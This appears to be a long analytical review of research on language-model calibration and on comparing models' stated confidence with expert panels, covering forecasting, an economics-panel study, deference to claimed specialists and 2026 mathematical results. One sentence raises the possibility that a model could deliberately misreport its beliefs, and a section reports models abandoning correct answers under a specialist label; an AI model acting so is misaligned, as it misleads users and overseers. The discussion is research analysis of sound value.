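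In 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on two tests with different weaknesses. But ForecastBench lets entrants add search tools, train models further and combine several models, and Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones and gathers recent news before it forecasts. Someone who asks a single chatbot without search for the probability of a recession shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

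### An expert panel's early answer

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of forecasts about AI's progress and effects. Its fifth wave, published in February 2026, asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The institute's summary gave the impression that superforecasters were "bullish" about AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes that impression, based on the full report.

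No published study seems to have given language models the panel's questions and compared the two sets of forecasts, but at least one question already has an answer. The panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published it as millions of lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced an AI-assisted solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. The panel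 had considered such an event somewhat more likely than not, and it happened about 14 years before the deadline.

One "yes" outcome is weak evidence that the panel badly underestimated AI. The panel's 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 when the event happens, while a 90% forecast would get 0.01. Yet the outcome was only 1.5 times as likely under the 90% forecast as under the panel's (0.9 divided by 0.6). If the panel was well calibrated, 60% of the events it rates at 60% should happen, and this may have been one of them.

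The solution's early date is more informative than the fact that one was found. Suppose the panel's 60% meant that, in each of the 15 years, a problem still unsolved had the same chance of being solved. That chance would be about 6% a year, or about 12% over the first two years. On this assumption, the panel should have been fairly surprised. But the 60% figure doesn't show how individual experts spread their probabilities over time, and half of them gave 60% or more.

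Scoring questions early can also mislead when their deadlines are distant, because they can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a panel gave well-calibrated forecasts of 60% by 2040 on 100 unrelated questions of this kind. After two years, about 12 would have resolved, all of them "yes". A calibration check on those 12 would show that events given a 60% probability happened 100% of the time, so the panel would look far too cautious even though its forecasts were well calibrated.

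The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, avoided this by scoring 38 questions that had all resolved by mid-2025. It covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022, some superforecasters and others specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Even 38 questions is a small sample for judging calibration. If every forecast had been 60% and the events were independent, the share of events that happened would have a standard error of 8 percentage points.

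## How much does the result depend on how the model is asked?

Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that they used a single prompt and so did not test the effect of its wording. The answer scale alone may have affected the results considerably, since the models answered "strongly agree" 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the economists. Most of the models' "strongly agree" answers probably came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave that response to about 12 of the 885 propositions.

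Gürdal and Torul think the models show more conviction in their reasoning than in their votes. They suggest that training on human feedback makes models sound neutral, which suppresses conviction when they pick an answer.

The votes fit this explanation poorly. Training that suppressed conviction should have made both extremes rare, but the models chose "strongly disagree" almost as often as the economists who voted (2.7% against 3.8%). The models also voted "uncertain" less often than the economists and gave higher confidence ratings, whereas such training should have had the opposite effect. A direct test would compare the same model before and after this training, which the study did not do.

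The temperature of 0 may explain part of the shortage of "strongly agree" answers, because at that setting a model gives only its most probable answer, even when it considers others plausible. The prompt also asked for a confidence rating, so a model could express a strong view as "agree, 9". But neither explanation accounts for the models' greater use of "strongly disagree".

### Inferring votes from the written reasons

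Each model had also written a sentence or two of reasoning, from which Gürdal and Torul estimated a second set of votes. They adapted a method called semantic similarity rating from consumer research. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, had introduced it because models that rated products directly mostly answered 3 out of 5, while real consumers mostly answered 4 or 5. In the economics study, it worked like this:

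1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five reference statements for each proposition, one typical justification for each answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".
2. An embedding model turned each reference statement and each model's reasoning into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity.
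3. A function called softmax converted the five similarities into weights that add up to 1.
4. The weighted average of the five answers, numbered 1 to 5, gave the "expected vote".

If $s_k$ is the similarity to the reference statement for answer $k$, the weights and the expected vote are

$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{s_j/T}} \qquad \text{expected vote} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,w_k$$

Here $T$ controls how much of the weight goes to the most similar statement, and is separate from the temperature at which the models answered. Gürdal and Torul set it to 0.01. If the similarities from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.75, then "agree" gets 66% of the weight and "strongly agree" 24%, for an expected vote of 4.1. With $T$ at 0.1, the weights would range only from 14% to 25%, and the expected vote would be 3.3. Maier and colleagues make each weight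 proportional to how far the similarity exceeds the lowest of the five, which would give an expected vote of 3.8.

Across all models and propositions, "strongly agree" received 22.3% of the weight, "agree" 24.2%, "uncertain" 18.7%, "disagree" 20.9% and "strongly disagree" 13.9%. These shares are not far from the even 20% each that a method unable to tell the answers apart might produce. The two extremes together received 36%, less than the 40% of an even split, yet Gürdal and Torul describe the pattern as polarized and take it as evidence of hidden conviction.

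These weights are closer to the economists' votes than the models' own votes are, with a total variation distance of 0.23 instead of 0.30, but an even split would also be closer, at 0.26. Maier and colleagues' study shows why a realistic spread isn't enough. When they removed the demographic details from their prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings matched the spread of real consumers' ratings more closely, but were much worse at predicting which products people preferred.

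Agreement with the panel on individual propositions is a better test, and it got worse. The share of propositions on which the models matched the panel's modal answer fell from 58% to 34% on average. Every model's correlation with the panel's mean also fell, for example from 0.73 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models often reach the economists' answer by different reasoning. Measurement error would also lower agreement, and seems the more likely explanation. In the consumer surveys, the method improved GPT-4o's correlation with people's average ratings. But Maier and colleagues had tuned six sets of reference statements by hand for those surveys and averaged the results. They warn that the statements may not work as well elsewhere.

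An independent test also found the similarity method less accurate than asking a model to rate the text. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) applied a version of the method to 69 cases with known target ratings. It recovered the exact rating in about two thirds of them, and in 77% when it used the embedding model from the economics study. When models rated the texts directly, Claude got 87% right and GPT-4o got 83%. The similarity method's accuracy ranged from 33% to 90% depending on the subject.

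Vera Pichardo also found that a text's similarities to the five reference statements typically differ by only 0.05 to 0.10, even though the statements express opposite sentiments. With $T$ at 0.01, a difference of 0.02 makes one weight seven times as large as another, so small changes to a reference statement could move a model's estimated vote. Gürdal and Torul report that moderate changes to $T$ did not affect their main findings, but they do not report trying other reference statements. In Vera Pichardo's pilot, accuracy was 29 percentage points higher with everyday wording than with formal survey language, though there were only 17 cases.

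Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 15 models evaluated, and Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that this may have favored it. Under this method, it rose from seventh to third in exact matches, and its expected votes were the closest to its actual votes. Any advantage was not enough to lift it above two Gemini models in exact matches.

The same method produced the finding that the models' reasons lean toward economists who favor intervention, the opposite direction from their votes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated three well-known economists, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the more market-oriented John Cochrane. On 346 propositions where these two simulations differed by at least two scale points, 14 of 15 models were closer to the simulated Acemoglu. This is weak evidence about ideology, because the comparison used Claude's imitations instead of the economists' own votes. Also, if noise kept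 the expected votes near the middle, they would be closer to whichever simulation was more moderate.

Gürdal and Torul then compared stated confidence with the spread of the weights, which they measured by entropy. If a model's confidence reflected doubt in its reasoning, it should have been lower when the weights were more spread out. Twelve of the 15 models showed no significant relationship. The two newer Gemini models showed the expected link weakly (correlations of −0.08 and −0.07), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more confident when the weights were more spread out (0.08).

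They conclude that the confidence figures come from a process largely disconnected from the reasoning. But a noisy measure of doubt would correlate only weakly with confidence even if doubt and confidence were closely linked. The weights can also be spread out when there is little doubt. If a reason falls midway between the statements for "agree" and "strongly agree", the weights will be spread over both, even though the model clearly agrees. Having people rate the written reasons without seeing the votes would be more convincing.

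### The scale for confidence

Models also favor a few round numbers when they state their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models general knowledge, mathematics and other questions with known answers, and varied the range of the confidence scale. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common confidence ratings made up 78% to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

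GPT-5.2's confidence was slightly more informative on a scale from 0 to 20 than on 0–100 or 0–10. Dai and Wang scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0 means no information and 1 is the benchmark for full efficiency. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on the 0–20 scale, 0.92 on 0–100 and 0.90 on 0–10. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models still gave figures near the top. A 95 is only 88% of the way up that scale, so it means something different than it does on 0–100. The economics study's 1–10 scale may therefore have made the models' confidence a little less informative, but differences this small can't explain its main results.

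### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Keeling and Street doubted that a stated figure is a good measure of a model's confidence. One check is whether the model's decisions fit the figure. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with patient descriptions, using DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate one, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases each and five repetitions.

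The first test was whether the stated probability captured everything the model's decisions revealed about the patient. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% probability of being ill but diagnoses only some of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the decisions contain information that is missing from the stated probability. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict version of this test.

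To measure the discrepancies between the models' stated probabilities and their decisions, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. They call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, which is fair on average but less so for heart disease, where the reduction was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 18% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek R1.

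The second test was whether a model's choices shifted consistently in one direction as its stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. The results for six others were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way, and the remaining combination, Llama 4 Scout on fever, failed. Yamin and colleagues point out that even a model that passed both tests could be deliberately misreporting its beliefs. It could also be badly calibrated, because a model can act consistently on a probability that is wrong.

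Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that responses to different requests agreed more closely in newer models. They made 16 different requests about each case in three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They estimated a single underlying probability for each case from a model's responses and used it to predict the model's other responses. In the best models, one directly stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses.

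They also presented the same choice in three equivalent ways: as a rule to act whenever an event has at least a one-in-three chance, as a bet that wins two points or loses one, and as a decision in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was a bet, but this difference had largely disappeared in the strongest model they examined, GPT-5.6 Terra.

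A single reply can still be unrepresentative. When two of the models reasoned before giving a probability, about half of the variation in their figures for the same case came from differences in reasoning from one reply to the next. Researchers who want a model's typical confidence should therefore ask several times. With that precaution, a strong model's stated probability seems a reasonable guide to how it will act. It is less clear whether this extends to a rating such as "8 out of 10" on an economics proposition, because both studies used events that either happen or don't.

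### What happens when an expert disagrees?

A model's answer can also change when the prompt mentions what others think, as Koneru and colleagues found when their simulated user cited climate scientists. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) separated the effect of disagreement from that of prestige. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt of evidence. The models then reconsidered their answers under three conditions: with no opposing view, after being told that "another assistant" disagreed, or after being told that an assistant specialized in the subject disagreed. The other assistant gave no reasons.

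Disagreement from an assistant described as a specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. The table shows how much of the change came from the specialist label, measured in percentage points relative to anonymous disagreement.

| | Change in reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −0.9 |
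| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

The accuracy changes for Mistral and Claude could easily be due to chance. In a better-controlled test, the anonymous and specialist assistants gave identical arguments. The specialist label increased reversals by 4 to 6 points in three models, and by 2 points on average in four newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8.

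Reversals can reduce accuracy even when a model mostly abandons its wrong answers, because it has far more right answers to lose. If $a$ is the share of first answers that were correct, $h$ the share of correct answers the model abandons and $b$ the share of wrong answers it abandons, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,b - a\,h$$

In the test with identical arguments, 91.8% of GPT-4o-mini's first answers were correct. After the specialist's argument, it changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its correct ones. Its accuracy changed by $0.082 \times 0.700 - 0.918 \times 0.277 = -0.197$, a loss of almost 20 percentage points.

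However, the design makes deferring to experts look worse than it would often be in practice. The specialist always opposed the model's first answer, so if the model was right 90% of the time, the specialist was right only 10%. If a real specialist is right 95% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 14% of the questions. The specialist will be right in about two thirds of those cases, so a model that always switched to the specialist's answer would become more accurate. Tang and Lin's models did have evidence that settled nearly all the questions, so they could have checked the specialist's answer against it.

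The prestige of a source named in the prompt can affect a model's confidence as well as its answers. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) told models that a person endorsed an answer, and varied that person's stated expertise, for example from medical student to board-certified physician. The models followed the endorsement more as the stated expertise rose. When a high-ranking source endorsed a wrong answer, the models also became more confident in it. A prompt that mentions expert opinion could therefore bring both a model's answers and its confidence closer to the experts'.

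### The model's own view or its estimate of the experts' view?

The most useful experiment would be to ask the same model, in separate conversations, how likely a claim is to be true and what share of experts accept it, with nothing else changed. No published study seems to have done this, but a few have varied the request in related ways.

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the way six models were asked greatly affected their confidence ratings for religious beliefs but had little effect on those for scientific beliefs. When the models answered as a described participant, their average ratings for religious beliefs were between 5.1 and 5.5, close to the human average of 5.4. When they gave their own confidence, the averages were between 2.1 and 3.4. For scientific beliefs, the averages were 5.3 to 6.0 when they answered as the participant and 5.5 to 6.1 when they gave their own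 confidence. A study using only uncontroversial scientific claims could easily have missed the effect.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to 92 policy questions when they pretended to be a US voter and when they answered "as an LLM". Several models declined to take positions as an LLM. Those that answered most of the questions gave fairly similar answers in both roles, with an average kappa above 0.6.

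The commonsense study mentioned earlier, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, comes closest to the missing experiment. Models' own answers rarely differed from their predictions of most people's answers, but the two differed for 19 of 35 models on the aphorism "Life is not separate from death it only seems that way." Models can therefore distinguish their own answer from a prediction of other people's, though the study did not test predictions of experts' answers.

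Most published comparisons with experts don't separate a model's own credence from its estimate of expert opinion. When a model answers "agree, 8" to Gürdal and Torul's prompt, the 8 could reflect its credence in the proposition, its confidence that most economists would agree, or its guess at the rating a typical economist would give. Lacombe and colleagues' climate question is an exception, because it asked only for the scientists' confidence.

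## What does agreement with experts show about calibration?

Suppose researchers had separated a model's own credence from its estimate of expert opinion, and found that its own stated confidence matched the experts' credences. They could then argue as follows:

1. On these questions, the model's stated confidence matches the experts' credences.
2. The experts are calibrated on questions of this kind.
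3. The model is therefore calibrated on them too.

The argument works if the model matches the experts on every question, but a match on average isn't enough. Suppose experts give ten claims a probability of 90% and nine turn out true, then give ten others 10% and one turns out true. The experts are calibrated. A model that swapped the two sets would have the same average confidence, 50%, but only one in ten of the claims it gave 90% would be true. So even if the models in the economics study had been no surer than the economists on average, that alone wouldn't have shown whether they were calibrated.

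A close match on every question can fail too. Suppose experts give 70% to each of 100 claims, and 70 are true. A model gives 75% to the true ones and 65% to the false ones, so it is never more than 5 points from the experts. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$0.7 \times |1 - 0.75| + 0.3 \times |0 - 0.65| = 0.37$$

while the experts' is zero. Its Brier score is nevertheless better than theirs, at 0.17 against 0.21, because it can tell the true claims from the false ones and merely underuses that knowledge. The case is artificial, but it shows that only an exact match guarantees that calibration carries over.

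Disagreement with experts doesn't show that a model is badly calibrated either. Two forecasters can both be calibrated even if they never give the same probability. For example, one might give a 70% chance of rain every day, while the other gives 90% on half the days and 50% on the rest.

### How good is the experts' own record?

Testing whether experts are calibrated requires probabilities they wrote down before the questions were settled. Some are available from forecasting tournaments, but most fields have few. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of predictions about advanced AI.

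Expert estimates also depend on the question and the source. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to use, it was 2116. Framing the same milestone differently moved estimates by a further 10 to 15 years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. A language model could therefore match one of these sources by answering "2047" or "2035", but the match wouldn't show that its answer is well calibrated.

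Individual experts can differ just as much. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses his colleague Ryan Williams's estimate of a 20% probability that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow thought this nearly 20 points too high. A model that stated the average, about 10%, would match neither of them.

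### Two beliefs that failed in 2026

Mathematics offers a firmer test because proofs settle claims permanently, and AI systems settled many in 2026. Two of these results contradicted what many experts had believed or relied on.

The ordinary method of multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows and columns takes about $n^3$ multiplications. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how researchers lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. It can't be lower than 2, since the answer has $n^2$ entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that fellow complexity theorists often expressed "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. He doubted it because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had no strong argument for a higher value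 either.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Outside researchers soon re-proved the result, and Shpilka (2026) wrote it up for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

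The other belief was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. According to ETH, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains how OpenAI's algorithm disproved this. Apart from a much smaller factor, its running time is

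$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The fraction $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which the company also formalized in Lean.

Earlier statements of belief are more guarded here than for matrix multiplication. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow discussed SETH, a stronger version of ETH, and other unproved assumptions. He wrote that "we can't be completely confident that these assumptions are true" but thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Researchers also proved many theorems of the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". Someone can prove such a theorem while giving ETH only a 60% chance of being true, so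 a model trained on those papers could wrongly treat researchers' use of ETH as evidence that they are confident in it.

### What a model that followed the experts would have scored

Neither Aaronson nor Maier says what share of researchers expected an exponent of 2. Suppose that early in 2026, 80% of a panel had said the exponent was 2 and 20% that it was higher. The table gives the Brier scores of three imaginary models that gave different probabilities to an exponent of 2.

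| Probability given to an exponent of 2 | Most common answer correct | Random panelist correct (expected) | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

Scoring the models against the panel ranks them in the opposite order from scoring them against the truth. The model that stated 90% confidence would have looked excellent until the question was resolved.

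Neither that model's one bad miss nor the experts' two is enough to show poor calibration. If a well-calibrated field holds 20 independent beliefs at 90% confidence each, two will be false on average, and the chance that at least two are false is about 61%. At 99% confidence, that chance is under 2%. Whether the 2026 results show that the experts were poorly calibrated therefore depends on how confident they were and how many of their other beliefs held up, and nobody kept a full record of either.

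Several of the conjectures were proved. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) adds the unique games conjecture, one of the assumptions Fortnow grouped with SETH in 2016. SETH shouldn't count as an extra failure, because it implies ETH and so had to be false once ETH was.

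These settled claims aren't a random sample. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity, and the claims it could settle may differ from the rest in how often experts were right about them. The sample from earlier decades is also biased, because researchers who believe a conjecture mostly try to prove it, which leaves counterexamples unfound. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that belief in another conjecture that AI refuted had probably limited human progress on it. This bias complicates Fortnow's 2018 argument that people who dwell on past surprises are cherry-picking, since the vast majority of theorems went the way experts expected.

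Even in mathematics, whether a proof settles a poll question depends on how the question is worded. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that the proof of the 9/4 lower bound covers circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers, but not Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits. A poll that asked loosely whether computers can multiply matrices in about $n^2$ steps would therefore still have no agreed answer. The refutation of ETH is also narrow. The hardness results that relied on ETH have lost their support but may still be true, and the new algorithm yields no new result for the traveling salesman problem. Someone who had given 90% to "3-SAT takes exponential time" and 90% to "some problems in the same family do" should have lowered the first figure to zero and the second by much less.

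### When agreement comes from memory

A model that had memorized a poll could repeat it perfectly. If the panel was calibrated, the model's answers would be too, so agreement would still support a claim of calibration on the polled questions. That result may not extend to questions nobody has polled, where the model has no panel answers to copy, because agreement would show that the model had memorized the field's view, not that it can judge how strong the evidence is. This limits what the result implies for ordinary use, since few users ask a chatbot a Clark Center proposition word for word.

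Existing checks can't rule this out, because Gürdal and Torul's test at the training cutoff covered only two models. A model's answers could also match expert opinion without any poll in its training data. One sentence in a textbook saying that most researchers expect an exponent of 2 would be enough. Even if a poll is unpublished and a model can't memorize the votes, it can still learn the experts' opinion from other texts.

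Researchers could still test calibration on models whose training data end before October 2026, since those data don't include the answers to these questions. With web access off, they could ask such a model for its credence in ETH, the unique games conjecture and an exponent of 2, and score its answers against the truth. They would have to include every suitable claim from the period, not just the surprising ones. There would be many to choose from, since OpenAI's October release alone covered 372 open problems. Maier reports that OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts without computer-checked proofs, so it would be safest to use only results that have them.

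A comparable exercise isn't possible with the experts, because knowing the results now affects their memory of what they used to believe. Figures with a known date, such as Williams's, are valuable for that reason.

### Claims about values

No proof or later event will settle the Clark Center proposition that the government should do more to shrink the largest banks. Two economists could agree on how much this would reduce bailouts and raise the cost of loans, and still vote differently because they weigh those effects differently. A Brier score can't be calculated here because there is no outcome to score against. Some philosophers hold that claims about what ought to be done can be true or false, but they can't supply a set of correct answers that other philosophers would accept.

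An "8 out of 10" on such a proposition may express the strength of a preference more than a probability, so the models' lower match rates on these propositions can't count as poor calibration. A model can still be calibrated about related facts, such as whether most panelists would agree, or whether breaking up the banks would make a bailout within ten years less likely.

### A consensus that moves

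Expert opinion can change over time, even on factual claims. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to trace seven decades of opinion about superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance. Some do so at temperatures that the standard theory can't explain, and physicists still disagree about why.

Cheng and colleagues started from about 180,000 papers and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, nearly 18,000. GPT-5 mini scored from 0 to 5 how strongly each paper supported each of nine proposed mechanisms for superconductivity, guided by about 25 examples that specialists had labelled. It found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers. Early papers mostly supported the standard explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. After the discovery of copper-based superconductors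 in the late 1980s, support split among several rival mechanisms, many of which physicists still dispute. The researchers call the consensus "intrinsically non-stationary over time".

That shift is partly because the newer papers study different materials, and the standard explanation can hold for the old materials but fail for the new ones. The results shifted again when Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers and newer research techniques. Their formula multiplies a paper's score by its citations and by a factor of $e^{-0.05t}$, averaged over its techniques, where $t$ is a technique's age in years. A 40-year-old technique gets about 14% of the weight of a new one, so the method favors recent views by design.

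The scores changed little when Cheng and colleagues reworded the prompts, and somewhat more when they switched models. This shows that the method is stable, but not that it is accurate, since no survey of physicists was available for comparison. They also warn that citation patterns don't necessarily reflect scientific truth, and say that they found it hard to reach full consensus even among themselves.

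Expert opinion can also reverse on a claim that stays the same. *Watching Over the Zeroes* (2018) describes a conjecture from 1885, once widely believed, that would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. Belief in it began to reverse in the 1940s. By the late 1970s mathematicians were convinced it was false, and in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele refuted it. A model that always gave the conjecture a 10% chance of being true would have disagreed with the experts of 1930 and agreed with those of 1980.

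Expert opinion now sometimes changes faster than models are retrained. In Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch writes that he had thought 2.371 too ugly to be the final exponent, while 2.25 was "pretty enough". After another 35 days without an improvement, he would have concluded that 2.25 was probably right. A model trained in September would still have reported the earlier expectation of 2.

### A stand-in for the truth, or a fact to report?

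Some computer scientists argue for relying on expert belief where no proof exists. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, warns that there can be "too much skepticism in science", and that discarding all evidence short of proof won't bring researchers to the truth any faster. The 1885 conjecture supports him, because experts had found the right answer years before anyone could prove it. Most chatbot users also have reason to rely on expert belief, since they can't weigh the studies on a chemical or a tariff themselves. A model that ignored specialists on such questions would be discarding much of its evidence.

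The opposing view is that expert opinion is one more fact for the model to report. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the best example for this view. Early in 2026, a model could have stated with high confidence that many researchers expected the exponent to be 2, and separately given that value a probability of 50%. Both statements would have been sound. A user would have learned what the field thought and that little evidence supported it. If the model had combined the experts' confidence with its own, the user would not have learned that the evidence was weak.

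Expert opinion is evidence, and it deserves more weight when the experts have good reasons and have reached them separately. Aaronson treated it this way in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*. He defended his field's belief that P ≠ NP against the charge that it was "a fashionable dogma", yet he doubted the same field's belief about matrix multiplication. But expert opinion can't serve as the answer key in a test of calibration, because a model that gave it too much weight would get top marks and the test could never reveal the mistake.

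The developers' guidelines also put the evidence first. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, and notes that seeking the truth can take courage, including the courage to disagree with experts. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to give competing views attention in proportion to the evidence for them. A model that disagreed with an expert panel for good reasons would be following these guidelines, but modal-answer scoring would mark it wrong.

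### A study that would tell more

A better study would use new propositions and keep the panel's votes private until every model has answered. The panelists would give a probability for each factual claim as well as a vote. They would also predict how their colleagues voted, which would show how well an insider knows the field and provide a fair standard for judging the models.

The researchers would also ask the model to estimate the public's votes, in a request separate from those for its own credence and its estimate of the experts' votes. A sample of the public would answer the same questions in the same words. The researchers could then score the model's predictions for each group against that group's actual answers, and see whether the model's own credence is closer to the experts' answers or the public's.

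Measuring calibration requires many claims that have been resolved as true or false. If a model gives 70% to each of 100 independent claims, the share that turn out true has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, just small enough to detect overconfidence of 10 points. If the 100 claims were spread evenly over five confidence levels, the standard error at the 70% level would be about 10 points. A full calibration curve would therefore take around 500 resolved claims. Economics can't supply that many quickly, but mathematics might, if panels and models recorded their confidence in open conjectures before AI systems settled them.

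Such a study could separate three kinds of model that look alike on a published poll:

| | Published polls | Unpublished polls | Claims the experts got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats poll results from memory | Matches the experts | No reliable match | Wrong where it remembers a poll |
| Works out what experts think and adopts it | Matches the experts | Matches the experts | As wrong as the experts |
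| Weighs the evidence itself | Often matches | Often matches | Sometimes right |

Only the last column shows whether a model adopts the experts' view or weighs the evidence itself, and that column has no data until some experts turn out to be wrong.

Calibration on claims that resolve may not carry over to those that don't, which tend to be broader and vaguer. The researchers could reduce this problem by randomly choosing which claims to investigate further, from among those that a new experiment or replication could settle. For the rest, they could at least check that a model's credences are consistent with each other. For example, SETH implies ETH, so a model that gave SETH 80% and ETH 70% would have been making a mistake, and researchers could have spotted it years before anyone knew that both were false.
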